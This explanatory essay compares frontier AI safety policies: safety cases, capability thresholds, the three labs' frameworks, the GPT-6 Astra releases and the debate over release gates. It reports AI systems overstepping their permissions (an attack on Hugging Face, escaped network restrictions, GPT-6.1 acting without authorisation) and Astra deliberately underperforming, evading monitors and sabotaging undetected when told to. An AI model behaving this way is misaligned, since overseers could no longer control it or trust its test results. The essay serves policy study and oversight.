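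For the rarest disasters, engineers estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Suppose a model attracts 20 serious attempts at a major cyberattack a year, one in 100 gets past the safeguards, and one in 1,000 of those succeeds. The risk is then about one in 5,000 a year. Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of one in 100,000 for major cyber harm, without giving a period. If that is a yearly limit, the model exceeds it twentyfold, and its safeguards would have to stop all but one in 2,000 attempts to meet it. The estimate is probably too low, because attackers who are good enough to beat the safeguards are also more likely to succeed afterwards. It also covers only the routes to disaster that someone thought to include. Jackson and colleagues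 point out that reactor engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose model.

### Is it a ban by another name?

Nobody can currently write a safety case for a frontier model that meets aviation standards, so critics can fairly ask whether the rule would amount to a ban. Advocates' own papers acknowledge the difficulty. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a safety case covering all of a frontier model's risks did not seem feasible. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls for strict adherence to affirmative safety but concedes in the same passage that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training.

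Since the 2024 papers set out the idea, the UK AI Security Institute has made safety cases a research programme, and its staff have helped write templates for several kinds of argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI has begun to adapt the idea to training runs. But Feakins and colleagues found that the great majority of the published analyses were still qualitative. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported that there was no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, although the EU's code of practice already calls for developers to use it.

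One reply to the objection is that partial cases are better than none. A developer could make the case for one group of users or one application, then widen access as evidence comes in. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that affirmative safety will encourage such phased releases. OpenAI's plan to give selected defenders a less restricted version of Astra than the public gets follows a similar logic, though no regulator required it. The reply is good for limited releases but helps less with general release, where anyone can use the model for anything and a sound case about cyberattacks is no evidence about biological weapons. A regulator that accepted a partial case as a complete one would again be accepting safety that exists only on paper.

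Advocates can also make the requirements stricter as models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues note that it is easier to show that a system is safe when its abilities are limited, so a weak model could pass with a short argument that it is unable to cause serious harm. Most models would therefore face some paperwork but no ban. The most capable models would still have a problem, because the standard would rise just as that argument stopped working and before the others were ready. Their general release might have to wait for years. Buhl and colleagues accept this and say that sufficiently advanced systems should stay undeployed until someone can write an adequate safety case, which is more candid than denying that the rule would ban anything. This also differs from the halt that MIRI wants, because a developer could keep building and could end the delay with evidence, which gives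 it a commercial reason to pay for the research.

Aviation may be the wrong standard. Britain introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, when commercial reactors were already running, and the American reactor study came ten years later. British safety law often requires less than proof that a risk is below a fixed number. Whoever is responsible for a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues think this could help with AI, where even a tiny chance of extinction seems to outweigh every cost. But it can help only if someone puts a finite price on extinction, which a regulator would have to defend in public.

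## The case for matching safeguards to tested capability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already try to match a model's safeguards to its tested abilities, which is close to weighing each precaution against its drawbacks. Under this approach, a company can release a weak model with light safeguards but has to hold back a stronger one until better safeguards are ready.

The best argument for this policy is that risk increases gradually. Models that can find simple security flaws, which are a nuisance, will appear well before models that can break into a power company, so a developer that keeps testing should notice the danger early enough to respond. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity". Anthropic wants risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", where "exportable" means that other companies could adopt it.

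Strong safeguards are also expensive. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Applying these safeguards to a model that can barely write a working program would make it slower and more expensive without preventing much harm.

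Developers also learn from use. OpenAI (2023) credited "iterative deployment", releasing models in stages and learning from each, with improving its safety work. Testers can count how many attacks a classifier stops, but they will struggle to predict how often it will block a hospital technician who is repairing a server. A limited release lets developers learn some of this while few people can do damage. OpenAI planned little time for such learning with Astra. It released the model first to selected organisations in a programme named Daybreak Access and promised it to paying users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

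Developers may also have little time to prepare between capability levels. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and had one at Critical, the top level, by September, about seven months later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different objection in July 2026, arguing in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that a company that keeps patching the latest failure is "sitting on a time bomb". If the failures come from a deeper fault in the model's goals, each patch removes a warning and leaves the fault in place. This objection is weaker for misuse, because closing a known loophole leaves attackers with one fewer.

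### From a named harm to a signature

If-then commitments turn the policy into a procedure. Anthropic published its first set in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the same idea in 2023 and added that companies should be prepared to pause if the promised safeguards were not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies.

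A developer starts by naming a harm. OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explained. By "severe" OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be measurable because a company cannot promise to act at a certain level of danger if it cannot recognise that level. But the critics are concerned about dangers that nobody understands well, and those are the least likely to be measurable.

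The developer then sets a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, and a model needs to meet only one. A model meets the first if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. Words such as "many" leave room for judgement, so a test score alone is not enough to show whether a model has reached the threshold.

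The trigger for safeguards should also be set below the dangerous level of ability, because models improve between tests. Suppose hacking ability, on some measure, doubles every four months and the developer tests every two months. Ability then grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, between tests. A model at 71% of the dangerous level at one test could reach that level just before the next, so the developer needs to act at or below 71%. Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches its thresholds for the same purpose.

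Testers then have to try as hard as an attacker would. OpenAI assessed Astra with both automated tests and expert reviews. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the score might have come from answers Astra had seen in training. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

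Safeguards matched to capability can fail when developers misjudge what a model can do, as happened at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because, by Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI responded with a simpler rule that requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule still uses a capability threshold, but it relies much less on judging each model correctly.

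Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer must put the promised safeguards in place. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the clearest rule. Anthropic could deploy or store a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed it and the stronger safeguards were already working. The rule still allowed some flexibility. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it promised to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime.

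Finally, someone has to approve the release. At OpenAI, senior leadership does this on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before any broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

### The three frameworks in force

By early December 2026, the newest published versions were Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025.

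| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, misaligned models and automated AI research |
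| Thresholds | Written descriptions of dangerous abilities or uses | High and Critical levels for each harm | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels in some fields |
| Required safeguards | Anthropic sets its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and assesses the remaining danger in Risk Reports | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development as well | Security suited to the level, and a safety case before broad release |
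| Decision maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside review of Risk Reports | Senior leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Internal governance body |
| Conditions for exceptions | Some commitments depend on what competitors do | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Google DeepMind warns that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts similar ones |

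Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed pass-or-fail rule. It rewrote its policy in February 2026 to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, but it also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards fell short. A Risk Report lets readers judge Anthropic's reasoning, which a pass-or-fail result would not, but the report does not by itself stop development or release.

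Google DeepMind still requires a safety case before release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomed the framework's new Tracked Capability Levels and stricter security standard but found the governance section thin. It concluded that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

OpenAI's exception for rivals attracted the most attention when it appeared, and *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked it to growing competitive pressure. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for using the exception. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning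 is that withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. This is sound for a single release, but if every developer adopted the same exception, each could lower its standard a little in response to the last, and the least careful company would end up determining the standard for the others.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*, after the Hugging Face attack and the first signs that Astra might be Critical. It wanted to combine its new safeguards for training and release in one document. On 28 September it was still working on a framework for training runs, and by early December no revised *Preparedness Framework* had appeared. OpenAI has therefore made its most important decisions of 2026 under the April 2025 version and rules it announced in blog posts. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers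 its duties under the European Union's AI Act and may define catastrophic risk differently.

### Four layers at three stages

In an account dated 18 November 2026, OpenAI explains how its emphasis on alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring shifts as a model moves from research to internal deployment to release.

The sandbox matters most during research, when OpenAI cannot yet rely on an unfinished model to behave well and no customers need internet access. Its training environments for frontier models therefore have no access to the live internet, and several barriers separate them from the rest of its systems, as IT之家 reported.

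A sealed-off model is not much use to staff, so when internal deployment begins, OpenAI loosens the containment and relies more on alignment and close monitoring. For Astra, it added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). During internal use, monitors check for attempts to get around restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places.

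After release, some users will try to do harm, so blocking becomes much more important. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, scans what people ask for, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It also monitors the model whenever it uses tools. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before it continues. If a customer is running Astra in their own software, the task stops.

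This is a reasonable way to use imperfect safeguards, provided that they do not all fail for the same reason. It also puts the first serious checks well before release, which a rule about release alone would not do.

### GPT-6 Astra: a threshold that changed the release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, and it began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also paused some of the model's training for two weeks, and it held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

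The evidence for the rating was strong. In expert-led tests, Astra attacked a well-protected browser and built a chain of exploits that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a single file. It also combined several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI then had to deal with two routes to harm. One was a criminal using Astra for an attack. In the company's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If the attempts were independent, 20 of them would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915²⁰) of getting at least one answer. Because refusals alone were not enough, OpenAI added classifiers, account monitoring and limits on access. It initially gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small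 group of testers. OpenAI accepted that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The other route was an attack by Astra itself, without a malicious user. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. It was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. The model OpenAI released therefore seemed better behaved than Sol, but any misbehavior would be harder to detect.

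The threshold led OpenAI to spend time and computing power and to give customers a weaker product than the one it had built. It is harder to show that the threshold could have stopped the release. The April 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needed, and called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified them. OpenAI worked out the requirements after it already had the model, and announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough. A commitment constrains a company more when the company sets both the threshold and the required safeguards before it knows which model they will apply to.

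### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back for its behaviour

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had abandoned a planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things nobody had given it permission to do. OpenAI confirmed in its November account that it had held the model back.

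This is better evidence than the first Astra that test results can override a launch plan, because OpenAI gave up a release instead of only restricting one. It also shows why developers have to test every new version. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date and praised it for staying within its authorised scope, but weeks later a successor with nearly the same name fell short on that point.

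The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that capability thresholds constrain developers. The model failed because of how it behaved, and the *Preparedness Framework* has no published pass mark for staying within scope, so OpenAI decided how much misbehaviour was too much. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, because eight days earlier a model in training had got around its network restrictions, and the company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It therefore had good reasons to delay the launch whatever its framework required.

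The delay may not have lasted long, either. By 3 December OpenAI was referring to recent system cards for GPT-6.2, which report tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials or exceed their permissions. If GPT-6.2 genuinely passes, then a failed test led to a better model, as supporters of this approach hope. To be confident of that, outsiders would need to know the pass mark and whether OpenAI had changed it since September.

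### When the company marks its own work

The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credited OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra that were against its own interest, but objected that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Outsiders cannot tell whether another company's top level means the same thing.

The requirements can also be vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, found the framework's structure more sensible than before but objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. Without a required level of certainty, OpenAI can nearly always claim to have met its commitment.

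Developers can also change the rules. OpenAI's first framework included a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion, saying it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework the same year. Unless the two companies' models differ a great deal, at least one company has put the line in the wrong place. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months.

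Developers can fairly reply that the science is young, and that a company that could never revise its thresholds would be stuck with the mistakes of 2023. Some revisions have made the rules stricter or broader. The 2025 rewrite that dropped persuasion also gave much more attention to misaligned models in internal use, which critics had wanted. Developers also know their models better than anyone else does, which is a good reason for them to run many of the tests but does not justify letting them alone judge the results. The staff who judge the results may also change. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI insisted that the team remained.

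Outside assessors address part of the criticism. OpenAI admitted four organisations in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and METR would examine alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. He welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the access Altman had promised. Such reports could reveal that a test was badly run, but they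 are less likely to settle where a threshold should be.

Shared thresholds would address that more directly. Altman and Brockman proposed them at the end of November 2026, and InfoCom reported the details on 1 December. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI suggested perplexity as one basis for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or fragment of a word, that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

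Perplexity is harder to redefine after the fact than a phrase like "many hardened systems". But Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between companies and do not capture the gains from reasoning in steps. Two models could predict text equally well while one was far better at hacking. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its own internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

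OpenAI suggested that the requirements for passing the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because monitoring gets harder as models improve. By OpenAI's own account, Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessor. Developers could settle some questions now, before they have a finished model and a launch date, such as how much harder monitoring may get before a company must hold a model back. They could still revise their answers later, as long as the new rules applied only to models they had not yet begun to train.

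## The case against gates at release

With shared thresholds, the main check would still come when a developer decides whether to release a model. Critics of these gates think the effort would do more good elsewhere, though they disagree about what the real danger is.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the fullest version of this view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have large effects. In an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compared AI to electricity but expected its effects to take decades, because much has to happen between a new ability and any change in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say more simply that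 benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. That would give governments, companies and the public many chances to step in after release.

LeCun told Fortune in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He worries more that a few companies will control AI and decide what information everyone else sees. Advocates of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, care most about access. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) wrote in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that proprietary AI is too expensive and too centralised for most countries and companies to rely on. Donald Trump's administration objects mainly to making safeguards compulsory. TVW reported that developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before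 release under the administration's voluntary arrangement.

### Where the harm happens

Suppose a criminal wants the password of someone at a large company. He asks a model to summarise her social media posts and then to write a friendly email about a conference she attended. Marketing staff make similar requests every day. His own software sends the email and collects the password, so neither step is visible to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model strict enough to stop him would be useless to the marketing staff. They compare trying to build a model nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer nobody can misuse.

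If critics of release gates are right, even better tests of what a model writes could not tell testers before release what a stranger will do with it a year later.

The argument from context works well for phishing, where each step is ordinary, but less well for a request to build a working attack on an unreported browser flaw, which few people have a good reason to make. Security professionals are among those few, so the user's identity still matters, but a developer can check it at release. OpenAI did this when it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions. The argument is therefore a better objection to relying on refusals than to restricting access.

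### Defences that work against any model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Defences against phishing include email filters, safer browsers and staff training. The defence against hacking is to find and patch flaws before attackers use them. Defences against biological weapons include controlling dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a supplier can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus. These defences work the same way whether the attacker used Astra, a downloaded model or a textbook.

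Computer security offers some precedent for this. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with strange inputs until something breaks, have for years been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that fuzzers helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. They acknowledge that when internet worms arrived earlier, things went badly for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

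A gate can also keep useful tools from defenders. During the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Frustration over this led Nvidia to launch the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations that promised to share open security tools. Nvidia has a commercial interest in having many model builders, since it sells chips to nearly all of them, but the complaint was reasonable. OpenAI plans to give selected defenders a less restricted version of Astra, but this would help only those it selects in time.

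The most serious weakness of resilience is that it takes too long to build. Developers can produce a much more capable model in months, whereas a hospital may take years to replace old equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the US government has done little about it. They blame a political system in which many agencies have to cooperate and any of them can delay action. The policy they prefer therefore depends on a kind of government action that they say the US does badly.

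A gate doesn't solve this problem either. If a hospital network needs two years to replace its equipment, and open models match a restricted model after six months, the restriction protects the network for six months and leaves it exposed for the other eighteen. The delay is useful mainly if the network uses it to replace equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limits on access may help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. They object to making restriction the main defence, because a leak or a cheaper way to train models could remove that defence all at once.

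Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a similar conclusion, though she is more worried about the risks. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she largely accepts that advanced models could help someone kill thousands or even millions of people, but argues that a serious attempt to stop such models from spreading would fail and would damage freedom. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, by Brian Jackson (2026) of the research organisation RAND, makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson argues that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting problem, so a country's gains from AI will depend on how much is left after paying for the damage.

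Resilience is least convincing for harms that nobody can reverse, such as a virus that is already spreading between people. DNA screening would have to catch the attacker's order beforehand, and one careless supplier might be enough to defeat it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot does not supply. That is a good reason to think the risk is lower than it sounds, but it does not show that the remaining defences are ready.

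### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already possible. Supporters of open-weight models often rely on this idea, because an attacker who cannot use one model may use another. The security blog Educated Guesswork, in *AI security policy*, notes that sophisticated users can already use open models powerful enough for many purposes.

This invented example shows how much the alternatives matter. Criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to break into hospitals, and 60 would succeed with a new model's help.

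| What attackers can use already | Successful attacks a year without the release | With the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| A rival's model, which refuses some requests | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| An open model that is almost as good | 55 | 60 | 5 |

The new model is equally capable in every row, so a capability evaluation would give it the same score throughout, but releasing it does eight times as much damage in the first row as in the last.

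The effect of a release also depends on how soon an equally good open model would appear anyway. If nothing comparable exists today but one will arrive in four months, attackers will soon reach 60 successes a year whatever the developer does. Releasing now then adds about 13 successful attacks in total (40 × 4/12), which a four-month delay would prevent. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how bad the attacks are and what the model would do for everyone else.

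Judging releases this way lets small increases in risk add up. If eight developers each release a model that adds five successful attacks a year, the total rises from 20 to 60, though each developer can truthfully say its own release made little difference. OpenAI's exception for rivals has the same flaw. A regulator could avoid it by measuring each release against a fixed starting point as well as against the latest competitor.

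The comparison also works only if one model can replace another. This is true for a criminal choosing a tool, but not for models that cause harm on their own. If two companies each release a model that sometimes attacks other people's computers unprompted, the second model's attacks add to the first's. A developer therefore cannot excuse this risk by pointing out that a rival's model does the same.

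### How far open models lag

In May 2026, before Astra, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the gap between frontier models and what the public can use was "at most a few months". They counted both open-weight models and commercial services that sell access to closed ones as usable by the public, and they gave no measurement to support the figure. They also wrote, again before Astra, that open-weight models were "only months behind" the best closed models.

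If "a few months" means three to six, and open models lag by the same amount in hacking, an open model should match Astra's September 2026 abilities between December 2026 and March 2027. If none does by then, the case for restricting access becomes stronger, because the restriction will have provided more time than its critics expected.

A single figure for how many months open models lag behind can also mislead. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was enormous on one hacking test and modest on another, so an open model as good as Sol would look nearly useless on the first and close behind on the second. The lag that matters for a release decision is the lag for the specific harm in question. Restricting a model may also lengthen that lag, because developers who cannot use the model cannot study its output or train on it.

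### Who gains from a gate

LeCun accuses Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry, or its largest companies, bends rules to its own advantage. In a post on 22 November 2026, quoted in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, he claimed that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers since GPT-2, a 2019 model, so that governments would outlaw open models and "he would stay in control".

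Amodei had already denied part of this in July 2026, when he said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. His concern, as he told the US Senate in 2023, is that a company cannot monitor or withdraw a model once others have its files.

LeCun's accusation about motives is hard to check, and a rule could be a good idea even if Amodei profited from it. LeCun also has a company of his own, AMI Labs. The effect of the rules is easier to assess. If a safety case costs $20 million to prepare, OpenAI can afford it and a small company may not be able to. A threshold would exempt small companies with weak models, but not a small company that built a strong one. Open-weight developers would have a further problem, because classifiers, account checks and monitoring all depend on keeping the model on the developer's own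 computers. A rule that required those safeguards could keep the most capable open models off the market even if it didn't mention them.

Concentration would also create safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when many products rely on one model, a flaw in that model affects all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the most capable systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that making powerful models widely available would be the wrong policy if superintelligence turned out to be a real danger, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

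In June 2026, Yann LeCun described today's AI as a way of spreading existing knowledge and called blocking it "medieval obscurantism", according to Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*. He has compared such restrictions to Ottoman limits on printing, although NDTV noted that historians dispute parts of that story. The comparison suits a chatbot that answers questions about chemistry, but not a model such as Astra, which found and used browser flaws that nobody had reported.

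### Speculative risks and binding rules

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later observations ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category, and they doubt that anyone can calculate its probability. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject.

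*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, rejects the idea that governments can treat speculative risks as a separate, low-priority category. The asteroid example helps the critics, because watching an asteroid does not bring it closer, whereas finding out whether a very capable model is dangerous may require somebody to build it. This kind of uncertainty is a good reason to fund research, but also a reason for care while the research is under way.

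Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who read him as favouring limits on what companies can release, replied that such limits need stronger justification when they anticipate harm, burden people who did not cause it, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. They cite America's attempts to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. The objection to anticipating harm has lost much of its force for cyberattacks, since OpenAI's own tests demonstrated the dangerous ability. A law that Congress passed after public debate would at least not bypass ordinary lawmaking.

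That debate has not gone well for supporters of binding rules. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals of 30 November met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". The administration is avoiding a mandate more because of competition with China than because of Narayanan and Kapoor's principles about freedom.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

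The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents counted against the view that risks arise at deployment, because the models involved were still being tested. In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking. The last point matters most for resilience, because resilience takes time to work.

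They now want developers to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for more investment in containing and monitoring those agents. This brings them closer to people who would match safeguards to capability, but it does not make them supporters of release gates. A check at release would not have stopped models that had not yet reached release.

They also argue that the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the known incidents are only the ones that somebody noticed.

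Resilience offers some protection against a model that acts on its own, because patched software would resist an attack by a rogue agent as well as it would resist one by a criminal. Stopping the agent would be harder. Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center explained in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that someone would have to trace the harm to an agent, find the computers running it and have a way to force them off. Those computers might be in a country that refuses to help. An agent is much easier to contain while it is still on its developer's machines.

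The incidents did less to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse. Better containment at OpenAI does not stop criminals who have downloaded a model, and hospitals will need stronger defences against them however carefully OpenAI decides on its next release.

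## Do tests before release predict behaviour afterwards?

Affirmative safety and capability thresholds both depend on tests before release. A model may perform differently in use than in tests, and researchers call this difference the evaluation gap. How much the gap matters depends on what a developer wants to conclude from the tests. It may conclude that a model cannot do something because it failed when asked, that the model will behave well because it behaved well in tests, or that it is safe in general because testers checked every danger they knew of.

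Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Leading models also had "jagged" abilities, still failing at some seemingly simple tasks while doing well on much harder ones. Testers can't assume that a model that fails an easy task will fail a difficult one.

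### From a failed task to inability

A failed task does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may have worded the task badly, supplied poor tools or stopped too early. In elicitation, testers try to rule out these explanations by using better prompts, better tools and extra training until the model's results stop improving.

A model's harness alone can make a large difference to its test score. The harness is the software that passes the model its task, carries out its actions and controls what information it keeps in view. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing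 context. A tester with only the standard harness might have concluded that Astra couldn't solve a good part of the test.

ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies, because the standard harness favours no developer. The higher score is more useful for judging danger, since an attacker will use whatever works best. Even the higher score may understate what the model can do on other tasks, because users keep improving their tools after release and nobody can test a model with tools that don't exist yet.

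A model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected. This doesn't show that it would underperform unprompted, but testers can no longer assume they would notice a model holding back, so a failed task is weaker evidence of inability than it used to be.

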